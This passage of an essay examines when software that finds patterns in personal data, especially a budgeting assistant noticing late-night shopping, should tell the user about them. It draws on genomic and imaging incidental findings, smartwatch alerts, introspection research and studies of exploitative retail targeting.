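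Surveys show wide support for telling people about findings they can act on. *A Systematic Review of the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* (Ewuoso, 2016) covers 19 studies of what researchers, ethics boards, patients and the public thought. In 17 of them, most participants believed that researchers should return incidental findings. Many professionals were undecided about findings of unknown significance. All 19 studies came from the United States or Canada, and Ewuoso warns that attitudes may differ elsewhere. In Nigeria, for instance, someone can lose their inheritance and their place in the community because of a finding of misattributed paternity.

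People who have received a finding also tend to approve, but the evidence is thin. *Incidental Findings in Study Participants* (Schaare, Ward and Boccuto, 2022) cites a study that contacted 27 people about gene variants linked to a heart rhythm disorder. All 17 who responded thought researchers should report such findings, but the ten who didn't respond may have felt differently.

Participants may expect to hear about a problem even when researchers have said they won't report any. According to *SHIP-MR and Radiology*, which covers 12 years of whole-body scanning in Germany, people keep expecting this even after confirming in writing that they have understood. To avoid encouraging the expectation, some researchers elsewhere put their scanners in industrial areas and have staff wear street clothes. Users could easily expect the same of an assistant that reads their accounts, and take its silence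 to mean that nothing is wrong.

### The genetics list

When a laboratory sequences a patient's genome to explain one illness, it also collects data on thousands of genes unrelated to that illness. In March 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) listed 56 genes in which certain mutations cause serious disease, mostly disease that doctors can prevent or treat (Green, Berg and colleagues, 2013, *ACMG Recommendations for Reporting of Incidental Findings*). It recommended that laboratories search these genes in every patient they sequenced, including children but not fetuses, and report any such mutations to the patient's doctor.

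Patients could decline this only by refusing sequencing altogether. Green and colleagues argued that an informed choice would require counseling about many conditions unrelated to the patient's illness, which could be overwhelming and would become impractical as sequencing spread. To honor a refusal, a laboratory would also have to mask certain genes or ignore findings that might be medically important. Above all, they argued that doctors and laboratory staff have a duty to prevent harm by warning patients, and that this duty takes priority over concerns about autonomy.

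They admitted that the evidence on benefits, risks and costs was insufficient. Most of what doctors knew about these mutations came from patients who had symptoms or a family history of disease, and the same mutation might be less dangerous in somebody with neither. So they limited reports mainly to mutations already known to cause disease, or of a type expected to cause it, and left out those of unknown significance. They also worried that patients would take a report with no findings to mean that nothing was wrong, even though laboratories would examine the listed genes less thoroughly than the genes they were testing for a diagnosis.

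Critics objected that patients couldn't decline the extra results and that children would be tested for adult-onset diseases, which other ACMG policies advised against. *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes* describes another worry, that nobody knew how well these mutations predicted disease in the general population. If they predicted it poorly, reporting them would lead to needless anxiety and procedures.

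A year later, on March 27, the College changed its recommendation to let patients opt out, after a survey of its members found an apparent consensus that they should be able to (ACMG, 2014). The opt-out was all or nothing, so parents couldn't, for example, have a child tested for the childhood diseases on the list and put off the rest.

The list has kept growing, from 81 genes to 84 in July 2025 (ACMG, 2025). According to *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions*, the European Society of Human Genetics and the Canadian College of Medical Genetics oppose routine searching and want tests to stay as targeted as possible, while a French society and Genomics England have drawn up their own lists.

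The College was right to give way, since its practical argument was weaker than it looked. A patient who can't absorb counseling on dozens of conditions can still decide whether to hear about serious, treatable diseases as a group. The argument for a list is stronger, because experts have to debate each gene before any patient's result is at stake, and patients can know what a laboratory will look for.

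### Whether people have a right not to know

The patients' right that Green and colleagues overrode has a basis in the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights. The argument for it can be set out in four steps:

1. Learning about a risk to your health can change your life, and you can't unlearn it.
2. Reasonable people differ over whether they would be better off knowing.
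3. When reasonable people differ over what is good for them, each should decide for themselves.
4. So doctors and researchers shouldn't force the information on someone who has declined it.

The marathon runner illustrates the first step. On the second, the Bioethics Commission observes that the same information can seem a needless cause of anxiety to one person and make another feel better able to make decisions.

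The second step is doubtful when a condition is deadly and treatable. Hardly anyone would prefer to die of an aneurysm that a surgeon could have repaired, so a refusal may only mean that the person wasn't thinking of such a case. Wolf and colleagues therefore allow researchers to check that the person really wants to refuse, without revealing the finding. This is a sensible precaution, but someone who gets a call from a brain-scanning study asking whether they are sure will guess that there is something to know.

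People can decline findings by category without knowing what the findings are. Someone who watched a parent die of dementia may know very well that they don't want to hear about their own risk. Another objection is that such a decision isn't informed, but if full information were required, nobody could ever exercise the right to decline, since they would have to learn the findings first.

The third step assumes that the decision affects only the person making it. A mutation may affect that person's brothers, sisters and children too, and they might want to be warned. *Biobanking and risk assessment* notes that people who receive a finding may feel obliged to tell their relatives. This limits the right when others are in danger, but doesn't show that people lack it otherwise.

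Finally, someone can accept the first three steps and still think that a doctor's duty to prevent harm outweighs a patient's preference not to know. The Bioethics Commission leaves room for this view by asking doctors to respect that preference as far as their duty to the patient allows. Researchers unwilling to withhold a lifesaving finding may decline to enroll people who opt out of learning of such findings. If they have already enrolled such a person and unexpectedly make a lifesaving finding, they should ask an ethics board what to do.

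The right not to know is most convincing for untreatable conditions, where a warning helps least. It should also hold for most of what an assistant finds in a bank account, because few spending patterns are matters of life and death. The assistant can ask every user at the start whether they want comments on their habits or only on errors and bills. If it asked only the users in whom it had found something, the question would hint that there was a finding, as the researcher's phone call did.

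### What happens after people are told

Incidental findings are common but rarely urgent. In the studies that Wolf and colleagues collected, between 13% and 84% of research brain scans showed an incidental finding, depending on whom the researchers scanned, how they scanned them, and what they counted as a finding. At most 1.2% of participants needed immediate referral to a doctor, while up to 43% had findings that called for a routine referral.

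A referral can mean weeks of worry, more scans and sometimes surgery, and researchers make more referrals the harder they look. UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British adults, tested this on the first 1,000 people it scanned. It compared having radiologists systematically review every scan with relying on the radiographers who operated the scanners to flag anything worrying they happened to notice.

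| | Flagged as possibly serious | Turned out serious | Turned out not serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographers noticed it in passing | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Radiologists reviewed every scan | 179 | 21 | 158 |

The systematic review led to 16 more serious conditions being found and 145 more false alarms, about nine for each additional serious condition. Whether finding the extra conditions justified the false alarms depends on what the conditions were and whether finding them early helped. The counts don't show either. UK Biobank chose to rely on the radiographers.

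Researchers who do the scanning disagree about how much incidental findings matter. *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* quotes a manager whose center had scanned about 3,000 people a year for twelve years, with a few findings and no deaths from them. The manager said of the idea that detecting them saves lives, "I am not buying that." A neuroradiologist on a study of the general population called incidental findings a big problem. Age may explain part of the disagreement, since some neuroscience centers scan mostly young students.

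An assistant that checks every account for signs of trouble would face the same problem as the radiologists. Its false alarms would be less harmful than a biopsy, but it could raise them for millions of people.

### Watches that report a pattern

Smartwatches are more like assistants than scanners are, because people wear them all day for other reasons and the software sends warnings without a doctor's involvement. One of the largest tests of such warnings, the Apple Heart Study, enrolled 419,297 people in the United States. Their watches checked for an irregular pulse, which can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. Over about four months, 2,161 people, or 0.52%, received a notification.

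After a notification, the researchers mailed eligible participants a patch that records the heart's rhythm for up to a week. Of the 450 who returned one with usable data, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The other 66% hadn't necessarily received false alarms, because the disorder comes and goes and people put the patch on about two weeks after the notification. When the watch detected an irregular pulse in someone wearing the patch, the patch showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time.

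Even among the notified people who answered a survey after 90 days, only 57% had contacted a doctor outside the study. The study had no comparison group without notifications, so it can't show whether the warnings prevented any strokes.

In September 2025, US regulators cleared the Apple Watch's notifications for high blood pressure. The watch can't measure blood pressure, so its software looks for signs of hypertension in 30 days of data from the optical heart sensor. In Apple's validation study of more than 2,000 people, the software caught about 41% of those with hypertension and wrongly alerted about 8% of those without.

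Suppose 1,000 people use the feature and 200 of them have hypertension without knowing it. At those rates, the watch would alert 82 of the 200, along with 64 people who don't have the condition, so 56% of its alerts would be right. It would miss the other 118 people with hypertension. In an older group, where 450 of the 1,000 had it, 81% of alerts would be right, but about a third of the people who got no alert would have hypertension, so not getting an alert would be poor evidence that someone in this group doesn't have it.

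These error rates are tolerable because the notification leads to a further check rather than a diagnosis. It asks the user to measure their blood pressure with an ordinary cuff for a week and show the readings to a doctor, so a mistaken alert takes most people a few minutes a day. When an assistant suspects a duplicate charge, a receipt can serve the same purpose as the cuff. There is no comparable way to check the reasons behind late-night shopping, and the closest substitute is the user's own answer.

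### Illness in search queries and phone data

Search engines can pick up signs of illness that their users never mention to a doctor. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* (Yom-Tov and Cherlow, 2020) cites studies that screened people for diabetes, several cancers, eating disorders and depression from what they typed and clicked. This works partly because some diseases, such as ovarian cancer, cause symptoms that are harmless on their own, and the search engine has a record of them all when people tend to think only of the latest one.

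Yom-Tov and Cherlow compare these discoveries to incidental findings but see an important difference. Volunteers for medical research know that somebody will examine their data for medical purposes, while search engine users don't expect this, and the terms of use do little to inform them. In a sample of about 116 million users, only 0.05% opened the terms in one month.

They consider five ways of passing on a suspicion:

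- The search engine could display a prominent notice, as it does for people who search for ways to kill themselves. Yom-Tov and Cherlow would keep this for extreme cases.
- It could adjust the search results, so that someone who types "constant thirst" and probably has diabetes sees more pages about diabetes.
- It could show an advertisement for a diagnostic questionnaire to people who are already asking whether they are ill.
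- It could ask all new users whether they want health alerts, with "no" as the default.
- A separate service could monitor the searches of people who sign up for it.

Yom-Tov and Cherlow think the middle three options strike the right balance, especially the advertisements, because users can accept or ignore the offer. The separate service is best for consent, but they expect only a minority to join, probably a fairly wealthy one.

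Adjusted search results don't belong in that group, because the search engine would be acting on a pattern without surfacing it. A user who doesn't know that the results have changed can't ignore the change, or correct the guess by explaining that the thirsty person is their father. The advertisement is better because the user can see it, but a click on it is weak evidence of informed consent, although Yom-Tov and Cherlow count it as such. Asking new users seems fairest. An assistant could do this more easily than a search engine because it is already talking with the user.

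Health alerts can also make people careless. Yom-Tov and Cherlow cite a finding that only about 16% of people search for their symptoms before a diagnosis. Someone who relies on a search engine to warn them but never searches for their symptoms may put off seeing a doctor and get no warning.

Digital phenotyping raises similar problems. It uses data from phones and wearable devices, such as movement or typing speed, to assess someone's mood, thinking or behavior. In *Data mining for health*, Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues (2018) ask whether a consumer app that predicts a high risk of suicide would have the same obligation to report it as a medical professional. They don't answer the question, but they call for clearer guidance on when developers must disclose what their software finds. They also point out that people may not think of keystroke patterns as data at all, let alone health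 data.

For most moods, predictions fail the validity test, so no duty to report them arises. The models that Akre-Bhide and colleagues tested on new people were only slightly better than guessing at detecting sadness. A laboratory would have no finding to report from a genetic test that weak.

*Ethical, Legal and Social Issues of Digital Phenotyping as a Future Solution* (Tomičić, Malešević and Čartolovni, 2021) reviewed 151 publications on the subject. The most common ethical concerns included privacy, consent and a lack of research, but few publications mentioned the lack of professional oversight. This omission is strange because the medical rules depend on such oversight at almost every step.

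### Where the comparison with assistants fails

When a laboratory reports a mutation, Green and colleagues expect the patient's doctor to interpret it in light of the family history and a physical examination. Wolf and colleagues would have a researcher consult a specialist before telling the participant anything. An assistant that finds a cluster of late-night purchases has nobody to consult, and asking another language model wouldn't help much, since it would have the same records. But the user can check the finding in a way that a patient with a possible aneurysm can't, because most people can say whether they work nights.

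Consent is also weaker than in a well-run study, where participants hear beforehand what the researchers might find and what they would report. Someone who links a bank account agrees to let software read the transactions to help with money. That agreement covers a remark about a bill that has gone up, but not obviously a search for signs of insomnia or depression, even if the terms of use are broad enough to allow one. Wolf and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for people who never consented, under which the assistant would mention only grave dangers.

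No profession has a list of spending patterns worth reporting. Green and colleagues met by teleconference every week for most of a year to make their list of genetic findings, and called on 15 outside experts, but they and their reviewers still didn't always agree. A list of spending patterns could start with the billing faults that Anthropic describes Claude pointing out when asked, such as duplicate charges and unexpected fees. These are easy to verify, and the user can do something about them. A cluster of late-night purchases would be hard to justify including, because experts couldn't say what it means or what the user should do about it.

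Yom-Tov and Cherlow retell a dilemma in which a dermatologist in an elevator sees what looks like a cancerous mole on a stranger. Some ethicists conclude that doctors have a duty to offer their opinion in such cases, especially if the condition is urgent. The argument depends on the stranger not knowing about the mole, the doctor being good at recognizing cancer, and there being only one chance to speak. But an assistant that notices a shopping pattern will see the user again and isn't an expert on why people shop. The user made the purchases, so they may have known about the pattern for years.

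## Telling people about their own patterns

A user who has shopped at midnight for years already knows about the habit, but an assistant's interpretation of it may surprise them. When telling a user about a pattern, an assistant can state what the user did, offer an explanation or ask a question. Each needs a different amount of evidence and can hurt the user in a different way.

### Records, explanations and questions

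The statement "Most of your purchases this month came after 11 p.m." is true if the assistant has accurate times and a correct count, and the user can check both in the banking app. But the assistant could also have said that most of the purchases were under $40, or that most fell on weekdays. Because it mentioned the hour instead, the user may reasonably think that it sees a problem with shopping that late. If the message appears on a shared tablet, a partner also learns about shopping that the user may have kept private.

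Telling a user "You shop when you're low" implies that they have low days, that they shop more on those days, and that the mood causes the shopping. A bank account shows none of this. A mood diary could support the first two claims but not the third, because something else, such as working night shifts, could cause both the low mood and the shopping. The user may believe a wrong explanation because it comes from software that has two years of their spending data. Even if the explanation is right, they may already have known and not wanted to hear it from their budgeting assistant.

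Softer wording doesn't help much, since "You may be shopping because you're low" still puts the idea in the user's head. In the invented population of 1,000 users, an honest version would be "There's about a one-in-six chance that you have insomnia and low mood," and few people would want to hear that from a savings app.

Telling a user "you'll probably feel low tonight" could also make a low mood more likely, if expectations affect mood. In *Forecasting feelings*, Totterdell, Parkinson and colleagues had 30 people predict their moods for two weeks. The predictions explained less than 10% of the day-to-day variation, but moods were more likely to improve when people expected them to.

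An assistant assumes the least when it asks a question, although a question can still imply an explanation. "Are you shopping because you're low?" is barely different from telling the user that they are. "Why do you shop so late?" implies that the user owes the assistant a reason. "Would you like reminders at the time you usually shop?" assumes very little, and the user can answer it without revealing anything about their sleep or mood. But even a harmless question interrupts the user, and the answer may give a company personal information to store that the user wouldn't have volunteered.

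### How ChatGPT users reacted to inferences about themselves

People seem less upset by a program's conclusions about them than one might expect. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what software could infer from their chats.

The participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool the researchers had built. The tool extracted facts from the messages, for example that someone had asked for help with a sick-leave note. From these it drew inferences, such as that this person feels pressure to work while ill. It sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. In each category, the participant picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. This produced 215 inferences in all, twelve for each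 participant except one, who had eleven.

On a five-point scale, participants rated their comfort with the inferences at 3.97 on average. When they rated their feelings afterwards, "interested" averaged 4.33 and "upset" averaged 1.67. One participant compared the tool to a journal that showed things they had missed in their own chat logs. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

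Some of the discomfort came from misrepresentation. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one participant had pasted in as a fact about them, and it described another participant's single request as a habit. An assistant reading someone's bank records could easily make the same mistake by describing them as a late-night shopper after one busy week before Christmas.

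Participants were also uncomfortable with some accurate inferences that didn't fit what they expected the system to know or use. The 15 inferences they rated as accurate but uncomfortable tended to concern emotional matters, identity or confidential work. In other cases, they saw no use for the information. One participant agreed with an inference about how she planned things but couldn't see why the system would need to know it. Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to remember anything about family.

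Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. The 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute this, but she hadn't expected the system to infer it from her earlier chats.

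Participants could trace each inference back to the messages behind it and used this to decide whether to correct it or restrict its use. An assistant could likewise list the purchases behind a remark about late shopping. The user might then notice that half of them came from one grocery order that the store had split into several charges.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what:

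| Use of the inference | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose which ads to show | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns gave the platform an average rating of 3.56. People reasoned that they had chosen to use ChatGPT and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with advertisers and other companies. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two mattered more. One participant found visible recommendations less intrusive than a system that changed how it talked to them, which they called "creepy."

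These results probably make unrequested remarks look more welcome than they would be. The participants had signed up for a 90-minute session about inferences, unlike someone who gets a notification at 11:40 p.m. They were also mostly young and knew a lot about AI. On the other hand, the tool had picked half of the inferences for their sensitivity, so an ordinary selection might have caused less discomfort.

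### Can the person supply the cause?

An assistant that doesn't know why a user shops late can ask, but people are sometimes wrong about why they do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects many examples. In one, interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

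In another of their studies, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon," and later had to name things like a detergent. Memorizing related pairs doubled how often students gave the associated answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had said Tide, students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide."

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon saw that they could turn a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some participants had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. All of these participants credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

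Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior by judging what would plausibly have caused it, not by remembering how they decided. If so, an outsider should be able to explain it just as well. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the details' actual effects on their ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 with the effects on how much they liked her. Other women, who had only heard the details summarized, estimated the effects about as accurately in both cases.

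Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also noted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They expected people to be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that the stocking study concerns what caused the decision process, not the process itself. A shopper may know that she compared the weave and thought the last pair was the finest, even if she doesn't know that the pair's position influenced her. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an assistant much, because the assistant is looking for the cause.

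Newer experiments give more reason to trust what people say about how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. When people chose between movies, the average correlation was 0.57.

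Participants were also more accurate than outsiders about how they had made their choices, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. Morris and colleagues showed other people the same choices and paid them for accuracy, but these observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. Participants were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used, such as looking at only one feature. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with 17% by chance.

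The two lines of research are compatible. Morris and colleagues laid out the features in a table, told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and asked about it right afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that people had no reason to suspect. Someone explaining a month of late-night shopping has no list of possible influences and has probably forgotten many of the purchases.

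An assistant can often learn what it needs without relying on the user's introspection. "I work nights," "the children are asleep by ten" and "the sale starts at midnight" are facts about the user's life that the user is well placed to know. They may not fully explain the pattern, since a nurse who works nights might also shop because she can't unwind, but they rule out some bad advice. "I shop when I'm low" is a claim about what influences the user, and it would sound plausible even if it were false, so an assistant should treat it as a possibility to explore with them.

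Suggesting a cause makes the answer less informative. Suppose that 17% of users with a night cluster shop late because of insomnia and low mood. The assistant asks everyone with the cluster, "Do you shop when you're low?" If 80% of the affected users say yes, and 50% of the others also say yes because it sounds right, a yes raises the probability from 17% to only about 25%. Suppose the assistant instead asks, "Is there anything about your evenings that I should take into account?" If 40% of the affected users mention their sleep or mood, compared with 5% of the others, the probability for those who mention it is about 62%. However, most affected users won't mention either, so a user who says nothing about sleep or mood still has about an 11% chance of being affected.

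A mistaken explanation can also include a valid instruction. A user who says "That's just when I have time, so leave it alone" may be wrong about the cause, but has still asked the assistant to leave the pattern alone.

### What people do after hearing about their patterns

People may not react to news about their habits as the messenger hoped. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher found this in an experiment with a South American mobile phone company. Its customers paid for a fixed amount of credit each month and got a bonus on top. If they used it all up, they had to buy more without a bonus. The 64,147 customers in the experiment often bought more, spending about $113 a month on plans that cost about $38.

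The company called 54,089 of them, chosen at random, and encouraged them to move to one of its two most expensive plans, at least one of which would have saved them money based on their past use. Anyone who agreed would also get a $15 credit each month for three months. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers it had called left, compared with 6.4% of the 10,058 it hadn't. That comes to roughly 1,900 additional departures, while only 828 customers accepted the offer.

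People who accept an offer to upgrade are probably happier with the company to begin with. Just 5.9% of those who accepted left the company, so a company that looked only at them would have thought the calls a success. An assistant could make the same mistake if it judged its remarks by the users who replied to them.

Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher propose two explanations for the departures. One is that the calls made customers who had stayed on the same plan out of habit realize that switching was easy, and some then looked at other companies. In support of this, 8.2% of the customers who turned down the offer still changed plans within the company, compared with 6.5% of those who got no call.

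The other explanation is that the calls drew customers' attention to their past use and what they had been paying for it. Ascarza described this as "a wake-up call" in an article by Columbia Business School. The calls raised departures by 4.8 percentage points among customers whose monthly spending varied a lot, and by 2.7 points among those whose spending was steadier.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the sales pitch. Contact alone probably didn't make people leave, since another of the company's campaigns, which texted customers about a discounted handset, had no significant effect on departures. But that campaign involved different customers and no phone call.

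The departures hurt the company, but not necessarily the customers. The researchers couldn't see where the customers went. Some may have found a cheaper plan elsewhere, and others may have left in annoyance and ended up paying more. For an assistant that works for the user, a customer who learns what they are paying and leaves for a better deal is a success.

The calls don't seem to have changed how much people used their phones. Among customers who stayed, average monthly spending fell by $4.40 whether or not the company had called them.

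Information seems to work better when it arrives in time for people to act on it. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reported that annual account summaries had no effect on overdraft charges, balances or switching between banks. Customers who signed up for text alerts or a mobile banking app reduced their charges for unarranged overdrafts by 5% to 8%, and those who signed up for both reduced them by 24%.

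People who sign up for alerts may already be trying harder to avoid charges, so the FCA's *Sending out an SMS* studied customers whom banks had enrolled automatically. These customers' charges also fell substantially, according to the Financial Capability Strategy's *Time to Act*.

Reminders can also work when software picks the recipients. Ben-David, Mintz and Sade (2024), in *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope With Limited Attention*, used an algorithm to find users of a money app in the United States and Canada who were likely to overdraw their accounts. In a randomized experiment, reminders reduced these users' overdraft fees. It wasn't necessary to know why they ran short, because almost nobody wants to pay an overdraft fee and a reminder gives people a chance to move some money.

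Ordinary spending is a harder case, since people usually want what they buy. Sung Lee of New York University studied a Canadian bank's app that sent users a message when they had spent more than twice their daily average the day before. NYU Stern's *Fintech Nudges and Personal Finance Management* reports that the messages reduced spending by C$8.15, or 5.4% of average daily spending. Lee compared people who got a message with people who didn't. The comparison matters because most people spend less after an unusually expensive day anyway, so almost any message would appear to work without it.

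How an app presents numbers can matter as much as the numbers. Levi (2025), in *Personal Financial Information Presentation and Consumer Spending*, ran a randomized experiment in an app that combines people's financial accounts. The app converted each user's net worth into a monthly income for life. Users cut discretionary spending when the app presented this income as money to live on and prominently compared it with their past spending.

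Showing people how much of their budget is left may lead them to spend more. Pocheptsova Ghosh and Huang say in *Why budgeting apps lead to overspending* that this knowledge doesn't help people save, possibly because someone with $180 left on the 25th of the month feels free to spend it. An assistant meant to help a user cut back on late-night shopping could therefore do harm by telling them at 10:45 p.m. that they are still under budget.

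An average effect can also hide opposite reactions. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher cite a study in which households cut their energy use by 2% overall when they were told how it compared with other people's. Liberals used less energy, but conservatives used more.

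## Exploiting a pattern against the person's interest

A store that knows when a customer is most likely to buy can profit from the pattern without telling the customer. This is exploitation only if it goes against the customer's interest. A grocer who stocks more milk because families keep running out profits from their habits, but the families benefit too. The smart pantry that overfed its owner worked against the owner's interest, but not to enrich its maker.

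Whether something is against a person's interest depends on the alternative. Someone stranded at a station who pays triple for a ride home is still better off than if they had spent the night on a bench. Philosophers such as Alan Wertheimer call this mutually advantageous exploitation, because both sides gain but one takes unfair advantage of the other. When a seller acts on a pattern, the more useful comparison is with what would have happened if the seller had ignored it. By that comparison the triple fare is against the rider's interest, because they would otherwise have paid the ordinary fare.

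### The same pattern used for and against someone

| What the software notices | Acting on it for the person | Acting on it against the person |
|---|---|---|
| A user shops after 11 p.m. | Send a reminder at 11 of the savings goal the user set | Send a discount at 11 that expires at midnight |
| Several children live in a household | Keep enough milk in stock | Charge the household more for milk |
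| A rider's phone battery is low | Offer the nearest car first | Raise the fare |
| A traveler says money is tight | Recommend the larger refund | Use it as a reason to take a smaller voucher |

The first pair is the least clear. The reminder and the discount arrive at the same time, and whoever sends them may know equally little about why the user is awake. Derek, who regrets his midnight purchases most mornings, would be better off with the reminder and without the discount. But the discount would save Ruth money on late shopping she enjoys, and it would delight someone who waits up for sales. A reminder isn't always harmless either, since a store might send Derek "You left something in your basket" at 11 p.m. to sell him something.

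Persuasion is easier to tell apart from exploitation, at least in writing. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) classifies a sales assistant's reply as exploitative if it uses a customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take what the seller is pushing, to decide now, or to stop asking others. Arguing from the product's merits doesn't count, and neither does sympathy. "These headphones block more noise than your old ones" is persuasion, while "You've had an awful night, so treat yourself" is exploitation if the customer can't afford the headphones. The test works less well for timing, because a discount that arrives on an awful night can have innocent wording.

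Ordinary pricing doesn't depend on anyone's personal record. An airline that charges more on Fridays charges everybody more, and a pharmacy may add a night surcharge to pay its night staff. These prices can still be unfair, but the seller hasn't used what it knows about a particular customer against that customer.

### Why ignorance of the cause is a poor excuse

A seller might say that it can't be preying on anyone's weakness, since it has no idea why people shop at midnight. There is a good argument against this excuse:

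1. A store finds that its offers sell more at 11 p.m. than at noon.
2. Some people buy more at that hour because they are low or exhausted, and they regret it later.
3. The store can't tell these buyers from the others.
4. If it moves its offers to 11 p.m., it can therefore expect to profit from some people's weakness, even though it can't say whose.
5. A seller who can foresee harming customers needs a justification, and not knowing which customers isn't one.

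The last step is hard to deny. A manufacturer that knows one in a thousand of its toasters will catch fire can't defend itself by saying it didn't know which customers would be harmed.

The second step is an empirical claim, and how much it matters depends on the numbers. In the invented population, scaled up to 10,000 users, 2,300 have a night cluster and 400 of those have a harmful cause. Suppose an offer at noon leads 5% of users to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have, whether or not they have a harmful cause. At 11 p.m., the rate is still 5% for users without a harmful cause but 30% for those with one.

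| | Extra sales at noon | Extra sales at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 400 users with a harmful cause | 20 | 120 |
| 1,900 users without one | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 115 | 215 |

The store sees sales almost double. It doesn't see that the whole increase comes from the 17% of recipients with a harmful cause.

Now suppose that the other users also respond better at night, say at 10%, because parents finally have time to shop. Their extra purchases rise to 190, so about half of the increase comes from people who may be glad of the offer. The store can find out which case it is in by asking buyers a week later whether they are happy with what they bought, or by comparing returns for the two hours. A store that can test which hour sells best can test this too, so it is responsible for not knowing if it chooses not to.

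The argument's weak point is the word "some," because almost any offer reaches somebody who will regret accepting it. If one such buyer were enough to make a sale wrong, even selling chocolate would be wrong. The argument is convincing when much of what the seller gains by using the pattern comes from buyers who regret their purchase.

A common objection is that all retail works this way. Supermarkets put sweets by the checkout, where tired parents wait with small children. Bars have happy hours, and shopping channels broadcast all night. None of these sellers know why a particular customer gives in, and most people tolerate these practices.

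Since 2022, though, England has barred larger shops from displaying many less healthy foods at the checkout. A shelf of sweets also differs from an offer sent to one person's phone. The shelf is the same for everyone, and a parent who knows about it can pick another checkout line. An offer that reaches Derek in bed at 11:40 was timed using his own record. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes a related point about prices in Smalley (2026), *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, saying that shoppers used to have the advantage of being "essentially anonymous when the price is set."

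Individual targeting can also protect people. A store that knows Derek returns half of what he buys at night could stop writing to him after 10 p.m. The objection is only to how the store uses its knowledge.

Scale also makes the harm larger and harder to notice, though it doesn't explain why a single offer would be wrong. A shopkeeper who keeps selling whisky to a struggling regular sees him every evening and may become ashamed to continue. Software can send offers to millions of people without any employee meeting them, and can test hundreds of combinations of timing and wording to find the ones that sell.

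The argument from trust does explain why exploiting a pattern is wrong, but only for assistants. People know that a store wants to sell them things. Someone who links a bank account to an assistant has asked it for help and shown it things they would never show a store. If the assistant uses those transactions to time a sponsor's offer, it works against the person who asked for its help. A financial adviser who did this would be betraying the client, even if every shop in town already advertised at midnight. The comparison with ordinary retail therefore helps somewhat to defend a store's newsletter, but it does very little to defend an assistant.

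### Facebook and teenagers' moods

On May 1, 2017, *The Australian* reported on a confidential Facebook document. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, the 23-page document described monitoring posts and pictures in real time to work out when people as young as 14 felt "stressed," "defeated" or "anxious," and when they needed "a confidence boost."

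The document also described teenagers posting more about "building confidence" early in the week and more about their achievements at weekends, according to *Facebook helped advertisers target teens who feel “worthless”*, a press report from the same day.

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the premise of the story misleading and denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had used anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads. Facebook acknowledged that it had shared the research with an advertiser, and that the research hadn't gone through its usual review.

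These reports don't show that any teenager got an ad because they felt like a failure. But even if Facebook's denial is true, the research might help someone exploit teenagers. An advertiser who learns that teenagers worry more about their confidence early in the week can buy ordinary ads aimed at teenagers on Mondays and Tuesdays, without a tool for targeting emotions. The ads would reach insecure teenagers even though the aggregated data doesn't identify them.

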